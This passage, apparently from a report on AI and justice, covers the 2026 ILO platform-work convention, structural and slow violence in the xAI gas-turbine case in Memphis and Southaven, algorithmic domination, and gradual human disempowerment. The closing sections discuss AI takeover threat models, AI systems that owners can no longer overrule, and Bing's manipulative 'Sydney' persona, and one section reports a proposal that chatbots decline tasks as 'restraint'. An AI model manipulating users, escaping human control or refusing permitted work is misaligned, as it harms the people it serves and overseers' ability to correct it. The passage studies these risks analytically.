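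De Stefano (2026), a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, is more hopeful in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. De Stefano notes that the safety rules also protect the self-employed. Workers may leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their life or health in "imminent and serious danger", and De Stefano thinks this should let an online worker stop viewing harmful content without a penalty. It is uncertain whether courts will agree, since the harm from violent videos often builds up over months.

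Under the convention, governments that permit subcontracting through intermediaries must also decide which duties fall on the intermediaries and which on the platform. The Kenyan suits raise a similar question, but the convention defines a platform as an entity that organises or facilitates work through digital technology, using automated decision-making. The moderators worked for Sama, an outsourcing company, so a court might first have to decide whether the software that Meta gave the moderators made Meta a platform and Sama its intermediary. The convention would also make the law of the country where people work the preferred law for their contracts, though it allows exceptions.

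The conference ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance. The treaty takes effect twelve months after two countries have ratified it, and binds only countries that ratify. In September, unions in Mauritius were pressing their government to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. If Kenya ratified, it would have to apply the rules to platforms and intermediaries operating on its territory, including American ones, even if the United States did not ratify. Clients could still move the work to a country that had not ratified the treaty.

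## Structural violence and slow violence

Some harms in AI's supply chain, such as accidents in hand-dug mines, kill people, and "injustice" can seem a mild word for these deaths. The concepts of structural violence and slow violence let writers call such harm violence even if nobody attacked the victims.

### Tuberculosis in two centuries

Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who helped found peace research, thought of peace as the absence of violence. If violence meant only deliberate attacks, a country could be at peace while many of its people starved. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Galtung (1969) therefore defined violence more broadly, as whatever keeps people's "actual somatic [bodily] and mental realizations" below their potential, which is what the knowledge and resources of their time would allow.

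A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was hardly violence on this definition, because nobody knew how to cure the disease, but such a death today is violence because medicine could have prevented it. Galtung thought that deaths in earthquakes might one day count too, if people learned how to prevent them.

Galtung calls violence personal if someone commits it and structural if no one does. His example of personal violence is one husband beating his wife, and his example of structural violence is a million husbands keeping a million wives in ignorance. His definition doesn't require intent, because he thought an ethics concerned only with intended harm risked "catching the small fry and letting the big fish loose".

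The definition relies heavily on the word "avoidable". Galtung says violence is present when resources that could have closed the gap go to other purposes. Suppose a country builds a theatre with money that could have cured 1,000 people of tuberculosis. The theatre would be part of the violence, and so would almost any spending that could have saved a life elsewhere. Some of that spending may well be wrong, but we can't use the definition to identify which.

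The physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer brought the idea into medicine through his work in rural Haiti. He wrote about a woman named Acéphie, whose family had lost its farmland to the reservoir behind a hydroelectric dam. She began a relationship with a soldier, one of the few local men with a regular wage, and later died of AIDS. Farmer thought that poverty had put her at risk of the disease long before she met the soldier.

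Farmer and his colleagues gave free tuberculosis drugs to two groups of Haitian patients. One group also received a small monthly payment and regular visits from health workers. Everyone in that group recovered, compared with about half of the other group. The groups were small, but the result suggests that many deaths that doctors might have blamed on careless patients could have been prevented at little cost.

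### Harm that takes its time

The literary scholar Rob Nixon focused more on how harm unfolds over time. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), he describes gradual, scattered damage from causes such as toxic waste, oil and climate change as "an attritional violence that is typically not viewed as violence at all".

Such harm is hard to take to court because it is delayed. By the time a chemical causes cancer, the company that dumped it may have closed. The harm is also spread across many people, which makes it hard to prove. If pollution raises the number of deaths in a city from 8,000 a year to 8,010, it has killed ten people, but no family can show that their relative was one of them. Newspapers are also more likely to report an explosion than thirty years of slightly higher cancer rates. *Environmental Slow AI* (Utz 2026) emphasises that Nixon's argument is more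 about perception than speed, which is why Nixon thinks it so important to make slow harm visible.

Neither structural violence nor slow violence explains why a harm is a wrong. Galtung's concept identifies an avoidable gap between how people are and how they could have been, and Nixon's describes the form a harm takes. But someone who smokes for forty years in full knowledge of the risk may die slowly and avoidably without suffering an injustice. Galtung sometimes calls structural violence "social injustice" to avoid overusing the word "violence", which makes the two seem closer than they are. A theory of justice still has to explain why structural violence is unjust, and the dispute over bad outcomes and wrongs shows how hard this can be. Galtung's basic definition also applies more easily than Young's to a loss that all of humanity shares, because it compares people only with what they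 could have been, while Young's pairs people who lose with others who gain.

### The turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Connecting a large data centre to the electricity grid can take years, and xAI has relied on gas turbines to power both. Colossus 1 opened in September 2024, about four kilometres from Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood. It used as many as 35 turbines without air permits. According to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, county officials maintained that the turbines didn't need permits, although federal policy had long required them. The county issued permits for 15 turbines in July 2025.

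The turbines for Colossus 2 stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's regulator told xAI they would need no permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. A year later there were 69, with enough capacity to supply more than 1.4 million homes, as Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn most of the nitrogen oxides in exhaust into nitrogen and water. Mississippi has permitted a permanent plant of 41 turbines at the site, all of which must have it.

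Other developers have similar plans. In the first half of 2026, the American gas capacity in development to directly power data centres nearly doubled, to 189 gigawatts, according to a count cited in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

### What researchers measured

There is only weak evidence that Colossus 1 made Boxtown's air much worse. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues explain how researchers at the University of Memphis put the company's own emission figures into a standard computer model. The model predicted that fine particles, which can enter the lungs and blood, would increase by about 1 per cent from a level already above the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in particles, and two days of tests on the ground in June 2025 roughly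 matched the model. MLK50 reported that the city, in a single news release, described those tests as both "definitive and reassuring" and "only a snapshot in time".

For *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, an investigation in TIME (Chow, 2025), researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data to track nitrogen dioxide. Average levels in the area had risen by 3 per cent since June 2024. Peak levels had risen by 79 per cent immediately around the data centre but by only 9 per cent in Boxtown, according to Blavity's summary. The Memphis model had also predicted nitrogen dioxide levels, and found that they would stay well below national standards. Levels can rise and still be below the standards, so the two sets of findings may both be right. But a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the turbines from that of weather or traffic, and the neighbourhoods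 nearest the data centre had no permanent air monitors that could have settled the question.

The evidence from Southaven is much stronger. Qiang and colleagues used a satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide every hour of daylight. They took the level within 5 km of the turbines, subtracted the level 10 to 20 km away, and compared the result for April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the previous two years. The difference grew by about half the earlier level near the turbines. None of the other 655 urban locations they checked had shown such an anomalous increase in any year since 2020. The increase strengthened as more turbines arrived, and it followed the wind. Two other power plants in the area would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it.

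About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Of these, 76 per cent are Black, 27 per cent live below the poverty line, and two-thirds live in Tennessee, whose regulators did not authorise the turbines. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor.

Qiang and colleagues estimated that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, or 8.5 based on a newer study of how particles affect mortality. They calculated emissions from the list of turbines, modelled how these form particles downwind, and applied death rates from earlier research. Nobody has counted the actual deaths, and neither estimate includes asthma, ozone or the particles that the turbines emit directly.

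The emissions are uncertain. Qiang and colleagues put them at 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) estimates 870 kg an hour from satellite readings, about 19 times what they would expect from the permanent plant under its permit. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher estimate would mean about 18 deaths a year rather than four. Records of gas deliveries to the site fit the lower emissions estimate better.

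### Are the deaths avoidable?

Fitting catalytic reduction to every turbine that lacks it would prevent about 88 per cent of the estimated deaths, and on Galtung's definition those preventable deaths are violence. Switching to power from the regional grid might not have helped, because the grid still burns coal. When Qiang and colleagues included sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, their main model gave about the same damage per unit of electricity for the turbines and the grid.

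Whether the equipment is worth its cost depends on which deaths a regulator counts and over how many years. Over the 30-year life of a new turbine, catalytic reduction prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost. Over a one-year stay in Southaven, the benefit is only about 18 per cent of the cost. If Mississippi ignored deaths in other states, where 82 per cent of the modelled deaths occur, the benefit would stay below 30 per cent of the cost even over 30 years. A regulator could therefore reject the equipment after a careful calculation and still leave the country worse off.

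As Nixon's account of slow violence suggests, the deaths look too few to matter because they are spread over decades and across state lines, with half of them more than about 150 km away. The rules for ending the temporary permission make things slightly worse. Permission for the turbines with catalytic reduction runs out at the end of 2026, while most of the others can stay until between March and July 2027. Qiang and colleagues calculate that the average emission rate of the permitted fleet will therefore rise by about 16 per cent in January 2027.

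But parts of the case are immediate and visible. Neighbours hear the turbines day and night, and national newspapers have written about them. Gaffney interviewed Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven plant in a house she bought for $79,000. Her husband makes $21 an hour in landscaping. Their mortgage is only about $500 a month, and she thinks they couldn't afford to move. Her position is much like Sandy's, and the theory of structural injustice explains it better than Nixon's idea of slow violence does. Low incomes and cheap housing keep some families beside the plant, while the company and its customers gain computing power.

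### The lawsuits

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, alleging that the company had installed turbines in Southaven without the required permits. The NAACP wants a court to order pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI replied that it had relied on the Mississippi regulator's view that the turbines were exempt.

In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security. The court refused in October. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the government can end the lawsuit. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 30 October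 Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines don't count as mobile sources exempt from permits. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. Neighbours of the Memphis data centre filed a separate class action in September.

The NAACP also says the turbines follow a "familiar pattern" of asking Black communities to bear the burden of innovation. The satellite data support the claim about who breathes the pollution, but they don't show why xAI chose the site.

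If the NAACP wins, someone will be legally responsible for part of the harm, but a plant that complied with the law would also cause harm. According to Oil & Gas Watch, a study that the NAACP's lawyers commissioned predicted that the permanent plant would cause two or three extra deaths a year. The lawyers had an interest in a high estimate, but even a much lower one would include some deaths for which no court would hold anyone responsible.

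### Slowing AI down

Utz applies Nixon's idea to the design of AI products. Someone who types a prompt sees a chat window but not the power plant, the cooling water or the factory that made the chips. Many products also encourage heavy use. For example, the image generator Midjourney makes four pictures per prompt, and ChatGPT has a button to regenerate an answer.

Utz proposes five design principles to replace this abundance:

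- Restraint means treating not using AI as a real option.
- Sufficiency means fitting the size of an answer to the task.
- Selectivity means deleting outputs unless the user chooses to keep them.
- Material visibility means showing the energy or water that each request uses.
- Friction means adding a pause before expensive operations.

Utz also suggests measuring a chatbot's "restraint rate". Testers would give the chatbot tasks that an ordinary tool does equally well, such as sums that a calculator could do, and record how often the chatbot recommended the tool or declined.

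Nobody has yet tested whether these principles reduce harm, and Utz acknowledges the danger of shifting responsibility onto consumers. Another difficulty, as Memphis shows, is that the same prompt can do very different amounts of damage depending on whether a turbine has a catalyst, so a figure for energy use could leave out the fact that matters most to the neighbours. Mississippi could reduce the damage far more by requiring the catalyst than users could by generating fewer pictures.

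### Losing a skill

Some people worry that AI gradually weakens skills or attention. Galtung's definition could cover this, because it includes mental potential. He decides which losses count by asking whether people broadly agree on the value of what is lost, as they do for literacy but not for being a Christian. A student who never learns to write a clear argument because a chatbot always does it may have lost something comparable to literacy, while a driver who can no longer read a paper map may have made a sensible trade.

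The term "slow violence" fits best where a lost skill leads to physical harm. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Working without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. A patient whose doctor misses a growth may develop cancer years later and never learn why. But different patients came in the two periods, so the study can't prove that the AI caused the decline.

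Better evidence would come from studies that follow the same people for years, include a comparison group that doesn't use AI, and test both groups without AI. Researchers would also have to check whether people gained more from the tool than they lost, and whether a different design or more practice could have prevented the loss. To study attention, they would first need to agree on what a normal attention span is. Even a proven loss might not count as violence if people had knowingly accepted it.

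### Does the word still mean anything?

The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in "The Idea of Violence" (1986) that Galtung's definition is too broad. Under it, a baby whose crying exhausts its parents would count as violent because it keeps them below their potential. Coady preferred to keep the word close to its ordinary meaning, the use of force to injure people. He also thought that using a single name for war, poverty and oppression encourages the comforting but mistaken belief that they are a single problem with a single solution.

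Defenders of the wide definition can reply that the ordinary meaning of violence leads people to neglect deaths that deserve attention. If a gunman killed four people in Southaven every year, the police would look for him and newspapers would report it. Four deaths from nitrogen oxides lead to no arrests, and the families don't know that the turbines were the cause. Defenders call both kinds of death violence to insist that the second matters as much to the people who die.

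This is a good reason to count such deaths, but a weaker reason to call them violence. The word gets attention because people associate it with attacks, and it would presumably get less if they used it for every avoidable harm. It can also mislead, because people generally think they may use force to stop violence, and few who speak of structural violence would want Southaven's residents to destroy the turbines. The case for "slow violence" is stronger than the case for Galtung's wider term, because it refers to a specific kind of harm that monitors, courts and newspapers tend to miss. "Avoidable deaths" would usually serve Galtung's purpose just as well. If critics used that term, xAI could still dispute the estimate of four deaths a year, but it couldn't shift the debate to whether a turbine can be violent.

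## Domination and freedom under algorithmic rule

The people who live near xAI's turbines in Southaven have little control over how the company runs them. If xAI fitted a catalyst to every turbine, the air would be cleaner, but the neighbours would have no more control. Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic rather than the American party, regard such dependence on someone else's decisions as a loss of freedom in itself. They call it domination, the word Young paired with deprivation in her definition of structural injustice.

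### The kindly master

The standard example of domination without interference is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone, although the law allows the master to whip him at any time. Many liberal philosophers think of freedom as non-interference, or being able to act without obstruction by other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the slave has a good measure of freedom by that standard, which many people find hard to believe.

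Philip Pettit, the leading defender of the republican view, says the slave is unfree because everything he does depends on the master's goodwill. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to the Romans, who used *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on the will of a *dominus*, or master. On Pettit's best-known definition, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other could make, so a person can dominate another without ever interfering. Power is arbitrary, roughly, when the people subject to it don't control it.

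Interference can also occur without domination. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking up the drink. The friend limits what the alcoholic can do, but on the alcoholic's own terms.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that domination matters only because it makes interference more likely. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower a community but goes to live alone on a hill. If he will certainly never come down, it is hard to see what freedom the villagers have lost. The critics can also explain much of what is wrong with slavery. A slave who has to flatter his master can't be both rude and safe, so he has lost an option even if the master never touches him.

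The two sides therefore disagree mainly about a master who would tolerate anything his slave did. Such masters are rare, and a slave can seldom be sure he has one. On either view, lawmakers have good reason to remove the master's power.

### The woman who avoids men

Republican theorists disagree about whether a social structure can dominate anyone. Pettit says that only agents can, including organised groups such as companies and states. On his view, if marriage law gives husbands power over their wives, the husbands rather than the law dominate them.

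In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) tests this view on a mugger who points a gun at someone in a park. Pettit counts this as domination. But if the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, the mugger seems to dominate everyone he has noticed, including a man on the grass who hasn't seen him. If he dominates only the person he is threatening, domination seems to be the same thing as interference.

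Gädeke solves this by counting power as domination only if social norms and practices support it. In a society that punishes mugging, a mugger has opportunistic power, which he loses as soon as someone who can stop him turns up. He threatens his victims but doesn't dominate them. In a sexist society where men mug women with impunity, his power over women is robust because calling the police won't end it. He therefore dominates the women he has noticed but not the men, even though he could shoot either. It sounds odd to say that an ordinary mugger doesn't dominate someone he holds at gunpoint, but Gädeke can still condemn him for violence.

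Pettit and Gädeke disagree most clearly about an unmarried woman in a sexist society who avoids men altogether. She works on a helpdesk for women and lives in a women's housing project. On Pettit's view, she is at risk of domination but doesn't yet suffer it. Gädeke thinks she is already dominated, because countless people keep up norms that deny her equal standing and that she can't change. Gädeke calls this "systemic" domination, as opposed to "interpersonal" domination by a particular man.

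Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage*, agrees with Gädeke that the woman suffers domination, but agrees with Pettit that structures don't dominate. Suppose a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to get her out. He dominates her, but he would have done the same to a man. Now suppose somebody pushes only women into pits. Vrousalis calls this third party a regulator. The regulator makes the domination structural without itself dominating, much as a cathedral's roof lets the walls support each other without being a wall. States, individuals and norms can be regulators.

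Gädeke and Vrousalis have a good point, because the woman has already arranged her job and home around men's power, and "at risk" seems too weak a description of her position. But the kindly master's power is objectionable because he could stop being kind whenever he chose, and a society's habits involve no such choice. Gädeke therefore relies more on the woman's low status than on anyone's will. That low status is a serious wrong, though perhaps closer to what Young called oppression than to domination.

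Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) is also about status, and argues that people have a claim against being set beneath others in a social hierarchy. Kolodny thinks the republican view demands too much, because almost anyone could interfere with almost anyone else. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, replies that this objection has much less force against Gädeke, who requires a robust power. Kolodny also seems to require an actual superior, so Icardi thinks Gädeke deals better with the case of an unemployed person, who has a low place in the hierarchy but no boss to be inferior to.

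Icardi still finds Kolodny's "tempering factors" useful. A hierarchy is less objectionable if the encounter is a one-off, if the power covers only a few matters, or if the weaker party can leave.

### A courier, a claimant and a ministry

Hamilton argues that social media and advertising algorithms already dominate people. In one example, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so adverts won't spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master. The comparison is strained because Hamilton also says interference is unjust only when it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and nobody at the advertising company is trying to spoil the surprise.

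Hamilton is more convincing about the executives who can change what millions of people see. Users can close their accounts, but they will still live under the politicians whom other users help to elect. Naudts (2024) similarly argues in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* that without strong consumer and data protection laws, a company can change its algorithm whenever it likes, so its users are exposed to that power even if the company never uses it.

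Suppose a courier earns $600 a week through a delivery app. The company's software suspends any account with a fraud score above a set limit, and a review takes two weeks. If the software flags her by mistake, she loses $1,200 even if the company apologises and reinstates her. The company holds the power, since its managers chose the limit and can change it at any time. Muldoon and Raekstad similarly argue in *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy* (2022) that owners and managers dominate drivers and couriers through algorithms.

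The courier may have a right to a review that means little in practice. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing several drivers for alleged fraud. The courier would be safer if her company had never suspended anyone unfairly, but she might still accept badly paid orders for fear that refusing them would raise her score. Having three other apps ready to take her on immediately would help her more.

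A person who claims housing benefit has no alternative to the agency that pays it. Suppose the agency scores all claimants for their risk of fraud and stops paying the 2 per cent with the highest scores while it investigates. The legislature and courts are supposed to control the agency's power. A claimant can usually appeal, but if nobody tells her about the score, she can't dispute it. A considerate caseworker might phone her before stopping the money, but she can insist on the call only if the rules require it.

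The flagged claimants may have nothing in common except, say, that they moved house twice in a year. Naudts would not call their treatment oppression, because Young reserved that term for social groups. But on Pettit's account, the agency could still dominate them.

A country's tax office, hospitals and job centres might all depend on one company's language model. The provider could raise the price, change how the model answers or withdraw it. The agencies could negotiate a contract, but the citizens they serve would have no contract with the provider and might not know that it is involved.

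Hamilton describes a small case from 2024 in which Victor Miller used ChatGPT to build a chatbot that would run for mayor, and OpenAI cut off his access. Hamilton says this removed a potential candidate from the ballot, but that overstates it, because Miller himself stayed on the ballot and lost. Many people would think OpenAI was right, but the voters had no say in its decision.

A scrupulous provider might serve the country well for decades, but ministers might still hesitate to fine it for breaking some other law, because a quarrel could close the job centres. The provider would have this power without threatening anyone. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) defends the idea that agents can have power through a structure without acting, against the objection that they merely benefit from it. A second supplier would protect ministers better than a promise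 from the provider. The provider would have little hold over an agency that could switch in a week, but its power would be robust if switching took three years because the agency had dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

### Would a machine be a better official?

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, think republicans should often welcome automated government. They are concerned with systems that replace officials' discretion in applying the law, from red-light cameras to programs that decide on bail. Their argument runs roughly like this:

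1. An agent dominates people by having an uncontrolled capacity to interfere intentionally in their choices.
2. Officials have some discretion in applying the law, and so some uncontrolled power over citizens.
3. An automated system has no will or intentions, so it can't dominate anyone.
4. It can apply rules without leaving anyone discretion over particular cases.
5. Under the right conditions, it doesn't pass on the uncontrolled will of the people who built or introduced it.
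6. So, under those conditions, automation reduces domination.

Algorithmic rule avoids domination when the people's representatives introduce the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors everyone can accept. A bank's loan algorithm would probably meet none of these conditions.

The second premise is strong. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of American police, who may search someone on "reasonable suspicion". Pettit thinks discretion is acceptable if officials are trustworthy, citizens can contest their decisions, and citizens have equal influence over the law, which must rest on reasons they can all accept. But "reasonable suspicion" is vague, so courts often defer to the police, and a person who has been searched was still subject to the officer's will. A red-light camera, by contrast, can't penalise drivers out of personal dislike, so they don't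 need to win its favour.

Gädeke would reject the first premise. If domination is a matter of unequal standing, a machine that perfectly enforced the rules of a caste system would preserve domination. Sparks and Jayaram respond with a separate argument about equality, that nobody regards a machine as a social superior and that a machine can't apply a rule in bad faith. Both claims are true, but they help only if the rule itself treats people as equals.

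The fourth premise holds for red lights but not for reasonable suspicion. Somebody has to make a vague standard precise before it can be automated, which moves the discretion from thousands of officers to a few designers. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even a bad rule is better than an official's whim if people know it in advance, because they can plan around it. But people can't plan around a secret score. And if an agency used a language model to judge what is reasonable, the model might weigh the facts in ways no legislator had chosen, which looks a lot like discretion.

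Sparks and Jayaram admit in a footnote that their view of machines might not hold for very advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, a possibility they considered remote in 2022. It is less remote now that companies sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, although the ability to plan may not amount to a will.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a good test of the fifth premise. The program took people's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the earnings they had reported while on benefits. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then had no work and claimed benefits in the second. The program would assume he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so he would seem to have hidden A$13,000. The government sent unlawful debt notices to hundreds of thousands of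 people.

An elected government introduced the scheme, and no official's mood affected the averaging. Sparks and Jayaram could reply that it failed their other conditions, since people had to disprove debts they didn't owe, which were calculated from an assumption they had no reason to accept. That is a fair defence, but it means the protection against domination comes mostly from the conditions rather than from automation, and Pettit already sets much the same conditions for human officials. Automation still has the advantage of treating similar cases alike, but it can also repeat a mistake in all of them, whereas a bad caseworker harms only the people on one caseload. Hamilton accepts Sparks and Jayaram's conditional conclusion and sees it as compatible with his own warnings.

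Sparks and Jayaram explain why many people would feel uneasy about a machine sending them to prison. A citizen can resent an unfair judge, and that resentment may affect the judge. People can criticise a program, but it makes little sense to blame it, and its designers can often say they didn't foresee the case. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that being able to judge those who judge us may be a necessary part of living as equals.

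### Reasons, appeals, exit and shared control

Algorithmic power dominates people unless they have some control over it. The company or agency using the algorithm would have to give reasons for its decisions, and someone with the authority to reverse them would have to hear appeals. People would also need either a way to leave without losing much or a share of control over how the system works. A claimant who can't leave an agency's system needs a better appeals process than a courier who can choose among four apps.

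European law has strengthened people's right to an explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the European Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The ruling was a clear victory, but few people would take a dispute over a phone contract to Europe's highest court.

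The European Union's platform work directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, should help couriers. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and, if the worker asks for a review, reply within two weeks. It is too early to know whether these reviews will be more than symbolic.

The best figures on appeals come from American health insurance, where some insurers use algorithms to help decide which treatments to cover. The research group KFF reported in January 2025 that insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme for older and disabled people refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.7 per cent of these refusals, but 81.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. KFF's 2026 update found a similar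 pattern.

That means about 306,000 appeals succeeded and about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. The figures don't show which refusals involved an algorithm, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if even a quarter of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, insurers would have left more than twice as many errors in place as they corrected. Appeals can work well for the people who use them and still do little to control the insurer's power over everyone else.

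Robodebt had a similar weakness. Tribunal members repeatedly set aside individual debts based on averaging, but the government didn't appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method and officials kept using it. The scheme ended only after people took collective legal action against the government. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The option to leave also protects people less than it seems to when many organisations use the same software. Some of the job applicants whom pymetrics' algorithms rejected everywhere could leave one employer's hiring process, but the next employer used the same vendor.

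Amsterdam tried to share control over Smart Check, an algorithm meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. A 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* describes how the city tested the program for bias and consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the whole idea, but the city went ahead with a pilot. In the pilot, the program was biased in new ways and no better than the caseworkers, so the city abandoned it. The city behaved well in testing and stopping the program. But the council could only advise, and if the pilot had gone better, the city could have kept the program over the council's objections.

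## Can humanity as a whole suffer structural injustice?

Amsterdam gave up its welfare algorithm partly because the algorithm did no better than caseworkers. If it had been much better and cheaper, the city would have had a good reason to keep it, and eventually to stop employing caseworkers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) imagine choices like this repeated across a civilisation. They hypothesise that humanity loses its influence step by step as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, until nobody can reverse the process.

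Many writers on the dangers of advanced AI worry about a sudden takeover by a system that turns against its makers. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner asked. This seems to fit Young's account of how ordinary, lawful actions can add up to serious harm. But her theory is about groups that lose while others gain, and in this case everyone might lose.

### Why institutions serve people

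Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, cultures and states give people what they want fairly well, though far from perfectly. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need them, which is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed them. An employer who needs workers has to pay them, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated.

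In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI could do almost any job better and more cheaply, companies that kept human workers, or insisted on human oversight, would lose business to those that didn't. People would lose their wages and much of their spending power, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved on to others, but AI might be able to do those new tasks as well.

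Culture has also depended on people, so a creed that ruins the community that adopts it tends to disappear too. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of a culture, a creed could do people great harm and still spread. Kulveit and colleagues give the early, mostly harmless example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered later training data, and a few lines of text can now make other companies' models behave similarly.

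Oil states are the best existing evidence of how AI could affect governments. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. It might also not need human police officers or soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

A healthy state may fail to correct a bad economy. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone a generous income. This replaces the lost wages, but people now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying and advertising. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, as companies seek profits, states seek an advantage over their rivals, and lonely people seek someone to talk to.

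The outcome could be mild or severe. In "relative" disempowerment, people are richer than today but have less and less say in what happens. In "absolute" disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales points out that even if AI systems will gain vast power, it doesn't follow that humans will lose it, and that the claim that humans will lose power has received much less attention.

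The step from "institutions don't need people" to "institutions don't serve people" is probably the weakest in the argument, since governments support pensioners who will never work again. But pensioners vote and have children and grandchildren who work, so their case doesn't show how a state would treat a population in which nobody was useful to it.

### Structural risk and structural injustice

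AI researchers call dangers like this one "structural risks". Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added "structure" to the usual categories of accident and misuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks as harms involving several people, organisations or AI systems that "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by fixing one system.

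Calling a risk structural describes how it is caused. A bank run fits the definition, because each customer who hears a rumour has good reason to withdraw money, and together they can ruin a sound bank. But a structural risk can come true without wronging anyone, so the run is not necessarily a structural injustice.

Under DeepMind's definition, a risk can be structural even when particular organisations are to blame. If ten companies are all reckless and reforming any one of them would change nothing, the risk is structural and all ten are to blame. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, however, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that to him the word "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. By contrast, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

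Kulveit and colleagues make only the causal claim, and say in a footnote that they don't intend to argue about whether today's institutions are just. Anyone who wants to call gradual disempowerment an injustice therefore has to make that argument themselves. Young's definition is an awkward place to start because it pairs people who lose with others who gain, and if all of humanity loses, it is hard to say who the others are.

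In *Structural Harm, Structural Injustice, Structural Repair*, Wolff doesn't think anybody has to gain from a structural injustice, which gives some support to the idea that humanity as a whole can suffer one. But his reasons for calling a harm an injustice don't settle the question. One reason is that the harm falls on a group that was already disadvantaged, which humanity as a whole can't be. Another is that the harm upsets plans people had good reason to rely on. The loss could do that to everybody, but an earthquake could too, without being an injustice.

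### The owners gain first

Perhaps somebody does gain, at least for a while. In *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the first people to hand decisions to AI do very well. A financial firm makes better trades and a politician wins elections, so their competitors copy them. Boards and ministers find only later that they can no longer overrule their AI systems without doing worse.

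Suppose that a town of 100 people produces $10 million a year. Labour earns 60 per cent, shared equally among all 100, and the rest goes to the ten people who own all the capital. Each owner gets $460,000 and each of the other 90 workers gets $60,000. AI then takes over all the work and output grows fivefold. Without redistribution, the 90 workers get nothing and the owners get $5 million each. Young's definition of structural injustice fits this stage. Later, the owners' AI systems come to spend nine-tenths of the output on purposes that no person chose. The owners still have $500,000 each, slightly more than at the start, but people now direct only a tenth of the economy.

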